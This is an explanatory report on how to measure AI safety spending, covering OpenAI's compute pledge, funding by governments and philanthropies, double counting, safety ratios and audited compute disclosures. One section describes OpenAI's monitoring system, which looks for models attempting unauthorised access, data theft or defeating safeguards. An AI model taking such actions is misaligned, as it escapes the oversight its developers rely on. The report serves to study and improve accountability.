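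Publications are more useful for finding out what a company works on. If a lab publishes nothing on a subject for three years, that is a reason to ask whether anyone there is studying it.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

Safety pledges are easy to make, and their wording may leave a company a great deal of freedom. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a base that stayed fixed while the company grew, though many people remember it as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

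The period is ambiguous too. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute in the fourth year.

OpenAI's later growth shows how much the base matters. The Register's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money* reports that the company's computing capacity, measured by the electricity its data centres can draw, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Suppose the compute "secured to date" was the 0.2 gigawatts. A fifth of it, kept available for all four years, is 0.04 gigawatts. If the pledge instead meant a fifth of one year's use, spread over the four years, it comes to 0.01 gigawatts.

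| Year | OpenAI's capacity (gigawatts) | Pledge as a share, if 0.04 gigawatts | Pledge as a share, if 0.01 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 20% | 5% |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 2026, if capacity tripled again | 5.7 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The last row is an assumption, although Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* also expected OpenAI's compute to keep growing faster than the world's in 2026. The table probably understates how far the pledge shrank, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. But "secured" may have included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the base larger. Pledging 20% of each year's compute would have avoided both problems, but it would have cost far more.

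About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of even the 2023 base. The company set compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

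How much compute the team had depends on what the 1–2% is a share of. If it is a share of OpenAI's total compute in early 2024, when capacity was probably between 0.2 and 0.6 gigawatts, the team had 0.002–0.012 gigawatts. That is 1–6% of the 2023 base, and only the top of that range would satisfy even the reading of 5% a year.

OpenAI later said that it had promised the compute to AI safety and was still keeping the promise. The original announcement partly supports reading the promise as broader than one team's budget, since OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI offered the compute for aligning superintelligence and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, so counting ordinary product safety towards the 20% would be a strained reading.

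There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team got far less compute than people expected. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI as a whole broke the pledge, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company has not published a running total. A usable pledge would state the base in chip-hours, the amount due each year and the kinds of work that count.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

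OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that a new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine what the model did with its tools and look for unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

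The monitoring system covers only part of OpenAI's work. The company requires it when its more capable models use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. For Astra, the model that worried OpenAI most, the company requires it for all tool use. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute the system covers.

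That missing share determines how much of the company's total compute goes to monitoring. If monitored inference uses 10 of every 100 chip-hours, a 20% overhead adds 2, which is about 2% of the new total of 102. If it uses 40, monitoring adds 8, or about 7% of 108. OpenAI also says that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, so the 20% is an average.

| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of | Period |
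|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety research, without dual-purpose work or classifiers | AI research compute | 13–20 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Research on aligning superintelligence | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years from July 2023 |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 20% | Monitoring of models that use tools | The inference compute being monitored | August 2026 estimate |

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% cover entirely different activities, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes over three times as much of its compute to safety. Anthropic's figure excludes safety classifiers, and OpenAI's includes only monitoring. The 20% also doesn't show that OpenAI has kept its 2023 pledge, because running a monitor is a safeguard rather than research on aligning superintelligence.

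Monitoring costs are also an awkward measure of safety effort. If OpenAI's engineers found a way to catch the same problems with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10%. The models would be no less safe, and the company could monitor twice as much of its work using as much compute as before.

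## Counting public and philanthropic safety money

Outside the AI companies, governments and charitable donors pay for most AI safety work. Many of them publish budgets or lists of grants, so their money is easier to trace than a company's. But it often passes through two or three organisations before it reaches a researcher, and each may report the same money.

### Government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Their published funding covers very different periods:

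| Institute | Funding | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025–26 | Annual budget |
| The same, extra money | £120 million | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 |
| US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | Ceiling set by Congress |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million | Start-up funding | Moved from existing budgets |
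| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Planned budget |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million | From 2022 | Initial funding for the research centre that became the institute |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Not stated | Announced in 2025 |

None of these figures measures money actually spent. The EU AI Office also enforces the EU's AI law, so only part of its money pays for safety work. Japan's institute is part of a larger technology agency, so its cost is hard to separate from the agency's. If Singapore's money lasts five years, the American, Canadian and Singaporean figures each average $7–10 million a year. The British budget is about $89 million, more than three times those three combined.

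The extra £120 million is difficult to convert into annual spending because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't say what period it covers, although it gives a yearly amount for research on jobs. Added to the 2025–26 budget of £66 million, the money would give the institute £186 million if it is for one year, or £96 million a year if it is spread evenly over four.

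The £120 million is part of a £415 million security package, and it is the only large item that is clearly about the safety of AI itself. The rest mostly pays for using AI against other dangers, such as diseases and cyberattacks. Counting that money as AI safety spending would repeat the mistake nanotechnology agencies made when they counted work on water filters as safety research.

These figures also cover only cash. The British institute tests companies' models before release and can use public supercomputers, but its budget does not include the value of either.

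### Safety research inside larger programmes

Governments also fund safety research at universities, often together with companies and charities. The British institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended, started with £15 million, according to Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*. It later grew to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Canadian institute also backs the project. Adding the £27 million to the two institutes' budgets therefore probably counts part of it twice, and OpenAI's share may be counted again under company safety spending.

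The same caution applies to the UK government's £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, which opened in March 2025, because the institute runs it. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers awards of about $1.5 million for university research on subjects such as interpretability and control. Either agency could include the whole programme in its own total.

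Safety projects within general AI programmes are much harder to find. UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* explains that this includes work for the science department, which also runs the AI Security Institute, and that the funder's other budgets contain further AI money. A grant for "robust machine learning" could fund research on preventing dangerous behaviour or on making a factory camera work in poor light.

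Safety grants are also rare, which makes false positives a bigger problem than in a count of all AI grants. If 20 of 1,000 AI grants are about safety, a classifier that finds all 20 but wrongly selects 5% of the others will return 69 grants, 49 of them unrelated to safety. Someone has to read every grant the classifier selects, which is manageable for a few dozen a year and worth the time.

### How grant databases work

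To count philanthropic money, analysts collect the grant lists that funders publish, add grants from announcements and tax filings, remove duplicates and decide which grants concern AI safety. The largest database of these grants is probably Trace, run by Manifund, an online platform for funding projects. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that by 1 November 2026 Trace covered more than 4,900 grants dating back to 2007, worth $3.5 billion in total. It had covered $2.8 billion around its launch in August. Much of the increase probably comes from better coverage of old grants rather than new giving.

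Databases miss some grants, even from funders that publish their grantmaking. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, made 823 grants worth $35.5 million, but its public database lacks about 123, worth $4.9 million. Safety grants from general foundations are also easy to overlook. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for international dialogues on AI safety under "Special Initiatives" and a heading about democracy and rights.

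Where funders publish nothing, compilers have to estimate. Trace puts 2026 giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund at $25 million, while Manifund's bulletin projects $40 million, based on private communications. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled the apparent total for the first half of 2026 to reach an annual estimate of $354 million. The November edition instead uses $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed.

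### The best recent total

Manifund's bulletin lists 13 funders, and its figures add up to $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder ($ million) | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What was public by 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 287 in its database, plus at least 240 in grants missing from it |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No list of its AI safety grants |
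| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No total for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 63 recommended |
| Nine others | 62 | 338 | Mostly targets and estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and its $1 billion for 2026 also covers catastrophic risks beyond AI, so both figures may overstate its AI funding. Its public database understates that funding because it omits some very large AI grants. These include $160 million to the research organisation Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might act against their developers.

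The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, also supports causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each recipient to one or two causes based on its website and put AI's share at 86%, which would be about $30 million of the $35 million total.

A careful total for 2025 is therefore about $480 million to $620 million. The lower figure leaves out Coefficient's general catastrophic-risk fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's other causes. The upper figure includes both, plus $27 million that Coefficient said it had committed to safety beyond the main AI fund's listed total, $7 million from the Future of Life Institute, and about $20 million from the Astralis Foundation (a guess based on its first 18 months). Both figures cover grants by funders that focus on AI safety, and most of the grants are counted as dollars committed rather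 than paid. They exclude governments, company research and most general foundations.

The $1.85 billion for 2026 is a forecast and should be labelled as one when it appears beside the 2025 figure. It would also be hard to spend, because only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, according to Hazell's (2026) estimate in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. On average, each would direct $9–19 million a year at the 2025 total and $31–62 million at the 2026 forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient, but the amounts per grantmaker support its warning.

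### Pledges and payments

The OpenAI Foundation shows that a charity's wealth can far exceed its safety spending. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026). By late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. In June it was finalising at least $130 million for "AI resilience", which also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. From the payments, an analyst can conclude only that the foundation had paid out less than $200 million for AI safety.

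Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* valued the promise at $48 billion in October 2026. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports a $1.5 trillion valuation from the company's stock market listing in November, which would make the promised shares worth $75 billion. They would be worth $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that Bradley Olson considers. None of this money has been spent on safety yet, and little of it may ever be. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company, and it has named AI's effects on jobs as a possible use of the fund.

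Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and about half of its staff take part in donation matching. The $2.0 billion the company recorded for matching in the third quarter does not measure safety grants, because employees can put donated shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants later. The money might reach a safety group in 2028, or go to a malaria charity instead. It is safest to count it when a safety organisation receives it.

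Projections of philanthropic safety spending multiply donors' wealth by several fractions. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and asks how much donors can sell, how much they will pay out each year and how much of that will go to safety. For example, a $75 billion fund that paid out 4% a year and gave a tenth of that to safety would provide $300 million a year, or $150 million if the safety share were half as large.

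Share prices matter just as much. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading labs lost 80% of their value. The $300 million would fall to $60 million, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covered all causes and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares.

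### One grant in several budgets

Safety donors often use regrantors, people or organisations that receive money to give to others. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. Regrantors can find small projects that a large foundation would overlook, but each extra transfer is a chance to count the same money twice.

Suppose a donor gives $10.5 million to a regrantor, which keeps $0.5 million for its costs and passes $10 million to a research institute. A government gives the institute another $3 million. The institute reports a budget of $13 million and pays $1 million of it to a university team.

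| Organisation | Figure it reports ($ million) | First payers | Final users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Government | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Regrantor | 10.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Institute | 13.0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| University team | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 37.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Adding the reported figures gives almost three times the true amount. Counting only what the first payers (the donor and the government) provide gives $13.5 million, as does counting only what each organisation spends directly. The two methods can give different totals for a single year, because the institute may save some of the money for later.

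First payers are the better basis for a yearly total because there are few of them and the largest publish at least partial lists. Final users' accounts show better what the money bought, and can reveal donors who gave privately. But a total based on those accounts would need reports from hundreds of small organisations, many of which publish accounts late or not at all.

Manifund acknowledges overlaps in its table but doesn't expect them to change the overall picture, and a rough check supports this. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that gets money from Coefficient, expects to grant $11 million in 2026. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had given $2.8 million through Manifund by November. About $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund appears in both the row for that fund's successor and the row for Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share the cost of projects. Together these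 amounts are less than 1% of the $1.85 billion.

The overlap could be larger for Longview, which mostly recommends grants that other donors pay for. Counting by donor can also create overlap. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, so a table with separate rows for his giving and the fund would count that money twice.

Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and then donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The same spending could therefore be counted twice, in a safety total as the investment and in a global health total as the donated shares.

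### Free compute and model access

Companies increasingly support researchers with computing instead of cash. Nvidia has promised British researchers compute that it values at $250 million over five years (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for its own service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

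Suppose a company offers researchers credits worth $1 million at its normal prices. The researchers use 60% of the credits, and providing the service costs the company 40% of the normal price.

| Valuation | Amount |
|---|---|
| All the credits at list price | $1,000,000 |
| Credits used, at list price | $600,000 |
| Cost of providing what researchers used | $240,000 |

When a company gives researchers credits for its service, the right figure to add to cash grants is the cost to the company, because that measures what it gave up. Companies rarely publish this cost. List price is easy to look up, but it includes the company's profit and assumes that the researchers would have bought the service. It is therefore more practical to show the credits used at list price in a separate column and leave them out of the cash total.

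The choice can largely determine how big a project appears. The new British AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. With the proportions from the example, the full £200 million in credits would cost the companies £48 million, and the lab's total support would be £148 million instead of £300 million.

Compute that researchers buy with a grant needs no separate entry because the grant total already includes it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), for example, offered grants that could pay for compute and access to models. If a $100,000 grant buys compute with a list price of $200,000, the cash total should include the $100,000 grant, and the separate column should include only the $100,000 discount.

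### Checking the total against staff numbers

Multiplying the number of people in the field by the cost per person provides a check on spending estimates without relying on grant databases. Stephen McAleese's 2025 count was about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in other roles such as policy.

Anthropic's programme for early-career safety researchers gives a rough idea of what a safety researcher costs. Granted AI, a commercial site for grant seekers, reports in *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* that the programme pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month in compute. Over a full year, that is about $200,000 for the person and $180,000 for compute. At $200,000 each without compute or $380,000 with it, 1,100 people would cost $220–420 million a year, compared with $480–620 million in grants for 2025.

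Multi-year grants probably explain much of the gap. In 2025, Coefficient awarded BlueDot $25.6 million for three years, or about $8.5 million a year. If a third of all 2025 grant money was for later years, the comparable range would be $320–410 million, which is within the estimate from staff numbers. Grants also pay for courses, conferences and offices, which a cost per researcher can easily leave out.

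A headcount can miss academics who spend a few months a year on safety. Including them would raise the staff estimate and narrow the gap. But if some of the 1,100 work for companies or governments, grants don't pay their salaries, and the gap is wider than it looks. An analyst could settle much of this uncertainty by asking the 20 largest grant recipients for their staff numbers and actual spending in the same year.

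## Turning the counts into a safety ratio

A safety ratio divides safety spending by a stated total, such as all AI spending or research compute. Many published figures instead compare capabilities spending with safety spending, in the form "1,000 to 1". If safety's share of a total is *s* and the rest is capabilities work, the equivalent is (1 − *s*) ÷ *s* to 1, so a 5% share is the same as 19 to 1.

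The numerator and denominator of the ratio must cover the same organisations and the same period, in the same unit and at the same stage of spending. Everything in the numerator should also be in the denominator. If these conditions aren't met, the ratio can be wrong by a factor of ten even if both inputs are accurate.

### What each mismatch does

The most common fault in these ratios is probably that the safety figure and the total cover different organisations, because charities publish their safety grants and companies mostly don't publish their safety budgets. Suppose AI labs spend $50 billion in a year, including $2 billion on their own safety research, and charities give another $0.5 billion for safety. Dividing the charities' spending by the labs' spending gives 1%. Including both groups in both figures gives the correct share, $2.5 billion ÷ $50.5 billion, or about 5%.

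Government and private spending figures often cover different periods. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* uses the total funding that governments had announced so far for their safety institutes, and takes private AI investment from Stanford's AI Index. Announced totals can cover several years. Canada's C$50 million, for example, covers five, so dividing all of it by one year of private investment would give a ratio five times too high. The figures also differ because governments had only promised the institutes' money, while investors had already paid most of theirs.

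The safety share measured in one unit, such as papers, is a poor guide to the share in another, such as money. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, or between 32 and 99 other papers for each safety paper. If the average safety paper cost a tenth as much as the average other paper, a 2% share of papers would account for only about 0.2% of the money.

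To see the effect of mixing stages, suppose Alphabet had recorded $200 million of safety expenses in the first half of 2026. That is 0.25% of the $80.6 billion it paid for buildings and equipment in those months, but 1.5% of the $13.6 billion it charged as depreciation. Depreciation is the better match, because it and the safety expenses are both costs that the company charged to the same six months. (A full total would add Alphabet's other expenses.)

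### A worked ratio

The numerator and denominator of the ratio are easier to match with a compute allocation disclosure, because both come from the same logs. Dean and Larsen give two examples in which all the inputs are invented. The first is for a company developing AI at full speed, and the second is for the same company after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | After reallocation |
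|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use fed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the caption of their blog version, Dean and Larsen describe the 2% as part of the 19% for customers, but the column adds up to 100% only if the two are separate. The 1% in the other column is the difference between their figures for all capabilities compute (20%) and for capabilities research.

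Treating all non-capabilities research as safety research gives these ratios:

| Safety ratio | Full speed | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research ÷ all compute | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% | 11 ÷ 100 = 11% |
| Safety research ÷ research compute | 4 ÷ 68 = 5.9% | 11 ÷ 30 = 37% |
| Safety research and safeguards ÷ all compute | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% | 22 ÷ 100 = 22% |
| Safety research and safeguards ÷ research and safeguards | 8 ÷ 72 = 11% | 22 ÷ 41 = 54% |

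At full speed, the company could report 4% or 11% from the same logs. The last row adds safeguards to both the numerator and the denominator. Leaving them out of the denominator would give 8 ÷ 68, or 12%, but this isn't a true share because the numerator would include safeguards that the denominator doesn't. Other choices change the ratio less. Leaving idle chips out of the total raises the 4% to 4.3%, and counting the customer use that feeds training as research lowers the 5.9% to 5.7%.

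The choice of denominator also affects how large a change looks. Reallocation nearly triples safety research as a share of all compute but multiplies its share of research compute by six, because capabilities research shrinks at the same time. If the company had moved the compute cut from capabilities research to customers and left safety research at 4% of all compute, safety's share of research compute would still have risen from 5.9% to 17% (4 ÷ 23). The share of research compute shows the balance within research, but a rise in it is poor evidence that safety researchers got more chips. The share of all compute is better evidence of that, provided the company's total isn't shrinking.

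Targets have the same ambiguity. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks AI companies to devote 25% of compute to safety. In the full-speed example, that is 25 of every 100 chip-hours if the target covers all compute, but 17 if it covers only research compute.

Two denominators can also have similar descriptions but include different things. Gan models whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research, and finds that the answer switches from one to the other when research takes 64% of compute. Gan then compares this threshold with the share of Anthropic's compute spending that doesn't go to serving paying customers, which is at least 73%. But if 10 percentage points of that share went to free users and everyday internal use, research alone would fall just below the threshold, unless Gan's model counts those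 uses as research.

### Testing the claim of 10,000 to 1

The widely quoted claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on AI capabilities as on AI safety is hard to trace to a published calculation. A smaller ratio, 2,000 to 1, is attributed to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The attribution is third-hand, from Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris. The summary gives neither the year nor the two totals behind the ratio.

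An analyst can still test the 10,000 by working out the safety spending it implies, which is $10 million a year if capabilities spending is $100 billion. The British AI Security Institute's budget for 2025–26 is about nine times that amount, and philanthropic grants for AI safety in 2025 were roughly 50 times as large. For 2024, the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) puts global safety spending at just over $100 million. With the same $100 billion for capabilities, the ratio would be about 1,000 to 1. The $100 million probably leaves out companies' own safety teams, and including them would lower the ratio further.

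The claim still fails with a larger denominator. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected capital expenditure on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion this year. One ten-thousandth of that is $60 million. For Gartner's figure of $2.75 trillion for all AI spending in 2026, which includes phones, it is $275 million. Coefficient Giving alone had awarded nearly twice that, about $527 million, by 1 November, although some of its grants cover more than one year.

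The claim holds if safety spending is defined very narrowly. Congress let the US AI Safety Institute spend up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024, which is one ten-thousandth of $100 billion, but this compares one government office with a whole industry. It may be a fair complaint about public funding, but anyone who means it that way should say so. For AI safety spending as a whole, 10,000 to 1 is at least several times too high.

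A number of this size can also come from a different calculation. The same forum post draws on an analysis by the economist Charles Jones to suggest that the United States should spend 3,000–15,000 times more on AI safety. That multiple compares recommended safety spending with actual safety spending and doesn't include capabilities spending. Without context, the two kinds of multiple are easy to confuse.

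### Other published ratios

Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a ratio of 200–1,200 to 1 and acknowledges that it depends on how you count. The same $600 billion of capital expenditure can produce both ends of the range. Dividing it by $500 million, roughly the philanthropic total for 2025, gives 1,200 to 1, though the two figures are a year apart and cover different organisations. A ratio of 200 to 1 requires $3 billion of safety spending, which would have to include a lot of work inside companies. Globaia may have used other inputs, but including or excluding company safety work is enough to produce a range this wide.

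The estimate should stay a range, because averaging its two ends gives different results for ratios and for shares, and neither result is more correct. The midpoint of 200 to 1 and 1,200 to 1 is 700 to 1, or a safety share of 0.14%. As shares, the two ends are 0.50% and 0.08%, and their midpoint is 0.29%, or about 340 to 1.

The ratio of AI spending to safety spending is much lower when the AI figure includes only research. In 2017, a comment in the forum discussion *Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* put funding for AI research at about 100 times funding for AI safety research. Anthropic's figure for July 2026, 6% of research compute for safety, gives a ratio of about 16 to 1. Both leave out the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic's figure also leaves out every other company, including those that do no safety research.

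Plotting these figures by date does not show how safety's share has changed, because the trend depends on which figures are compared. Starting from the 2017 ratio of 100 to 1, safety's share would appear to collapse if the later figure were 10,000 to 1 and to improve sixfold if it were 16 to 1.

### Carrying uncertainty into the ratio

Every input to a ratio is uncertain, and the simplest way to handle this is to give each one a low, central and high value. The analyst then varies one input at a time, keeping the others at their central values, and records how much the ratio changes.

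Anthropic's costs for 2025 are a reasonable starting point. Epoch AI estimated them from press reports of the company's projections. A loss of $5.2 billion (before interest, tax and depreciation) on revenue of $4.5 billion suggests total expenses of $9.7 billion. The reports also gave $4.1 billion for training models, which Epoch AI treats as research compute. They put the gross margin at 40%, which suggests that the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, was spent on inference.

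Now suppose a lab with these costs devotes 6% of its research compute to safety (Anthropic's July share) and employs 150 safety researchers at $600,000 each, or $90 million in total. Its ratio for dedicated safety research is

(research compute × safety share + safety staff) ÷ total expenses = ($4.1 billion × 0.06 + $0.09 billion) ÷ $9.7 billion ≈ 3.5%

The low and high values below are judgements, except for the high value for research compute, which is $4.6 billion. We calculated it by subtracting the $2.7 billion for inference from the $7.3 billion that Anthropic's later filing gave for all compute and infrastructure in 2025.

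| Input | Low | Central | High | Ratio with low input | Ratio with high input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research compute | 4% | 6% | 9% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Safety researchers | 100 | 150 | 250 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Research compute ($ billion) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Total expenses ($ billion) | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |

The safety share of research compute is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the safety ratio. Analysts with extra time would do best to look for a better estimate of that share, because even a perfect figure for total expenses would hardly narrow the ratio's range.

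Setting every input to its least favourable value gives 2.0%, and setting every input to its most favourable gives 6.1%. That range is too wide, because four independent estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A common alternative is to take the amount each input moves the central figure of 3.5%, square the four amounts on each side, add them up and take the square root. The downward movements are about 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, which combine to about 1.0, and the upward movements combine to about 1.5. The headline would then be "about 2.5–5% of total expenses", with the 3.5% in the text below it, if it appears at all.

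This shortcut assumes that the errors are independent, but two of them aren't. If research compute was really $4.6 billion, total expenses were probably also $0.5 billion higher. Raising both gives a ratio of 3.6%, while raising research compute alone gives 3.8%. Inputs that share a source of error should therefore change together. The correction is small here, but it can be large when several inputs depend on one guess, such as the price of a chip-hour.

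The ratio also depends on whether safeguards count as safety spending. If they used 4% of this lab's $6.8 billion of compute, counting them would add $272 million and raise the central ratio from 3.5% to 6.3%, above the top of the range. It is clearer to publish one range for dedicated safety research and another that includes safeguards, because a single range covering both would wrongly imply that better data could settle which definition is right.

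Even good logs leave some error, which matters when a share is small. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error in a disclosure to about 6%, even if a company tries to game the disclosure. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is modest compared with the 64% share for capabilities research but larger than the entire 4% share for safety research. The true safety share could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

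### When the ratio falls and safety spending grows

A ratio changes whenever either half does:

new ratio = old ratio × growth in safety spending ÷ growth in the total

In 2023, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* reported that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling each year. Suppose a lab's research budget grows at that rate from $1 billion, and its safety budget starts at 6% of that amount and doubles each year.

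| Year | Research ($ million) | Safety ($ million) | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 120 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 9,000 | 240 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 27,000 | 480 | 1.8% |

A critic could report that safety's share had fallen by 70%, and the lab could reply that its safety spending had grown eightfold. Conversely, if the lab cut both budgets from their year 4 levels to their year 3 levels, its ratio would rise from 1.8% to 2.7% while its safety spending halved.

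Whether the ratio or the dollar amount of safety spending matters more depends on the work. Some safety problems, such as finding a reliable way to read a model's internal calculations, may cost about the same however much the lab spends on capabilities, so the dollar amount is the better guide for them. Testing and monitoring grow with the number of models and the ways people use them, so a falling ratio is more worrying for that work. Few labs could say how their safety work divides between these two kinds, which is a good reason to publish any ratio with the two dollar amounts used to calculate it.

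Chip-hours are worth publishing too, because prices change. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* also reported that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year. At that rate, if the whole safety budget went on compute, the $480 million in year 4 would buy about 22 times as much computing as the $60 million in year 1, though the budget is only eight times as large. Rising prices, like those for memory in 2026, have the opposite effect. Neither change affects a ratio that counts only compute, as long as safety researchers and their colleagues pay the same prices for the same chips.

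## Reporting rules and independent checks

Almost every figure used to calculate a safety ratio comes from the organisation being measured, which usually has an interest in the result. Outsiders have more reason to trust a figure if an independent party has checked it against the underlying records and if publishing a false one carries a penalty.

The most detailed plan for checking a company's figures comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In November 2026 it proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular, externally audited reports on how a company uses its compute. Lifland made the case for them, and Dean and Larsen described how to implement them a week later. The plan covers only compute, so a figure for safety spending would also have to include salaries and other costs.

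### From logs to an audited disclosure

The company first collects its computing logs in one database. Each research job's record links to its code and data, to any jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it. These links matter because agents start some research jobs themselves, and a team's name may then be a poor guide to the job's purpose.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip. Suppose safety researchers use 200 hours on H100s and everyone else uses 800 hours on a newer chip. If the newer chip does 2.5 times as much work per hour, safety's share is 200 ÷ (200 + 2,000), or 9.1%. If it does four times as much, the share is 5.9%. Both ratios could be right for the same chip, because its advantage depends on the task and real jobs rarely reach the peak speeds given in specifications. Dean and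 Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

People and AI systems then classify the jobs under Dean and Larsen's strict rule for capabilities work. A company that wanted to report safety spending in tiers could add the tiers at this step.

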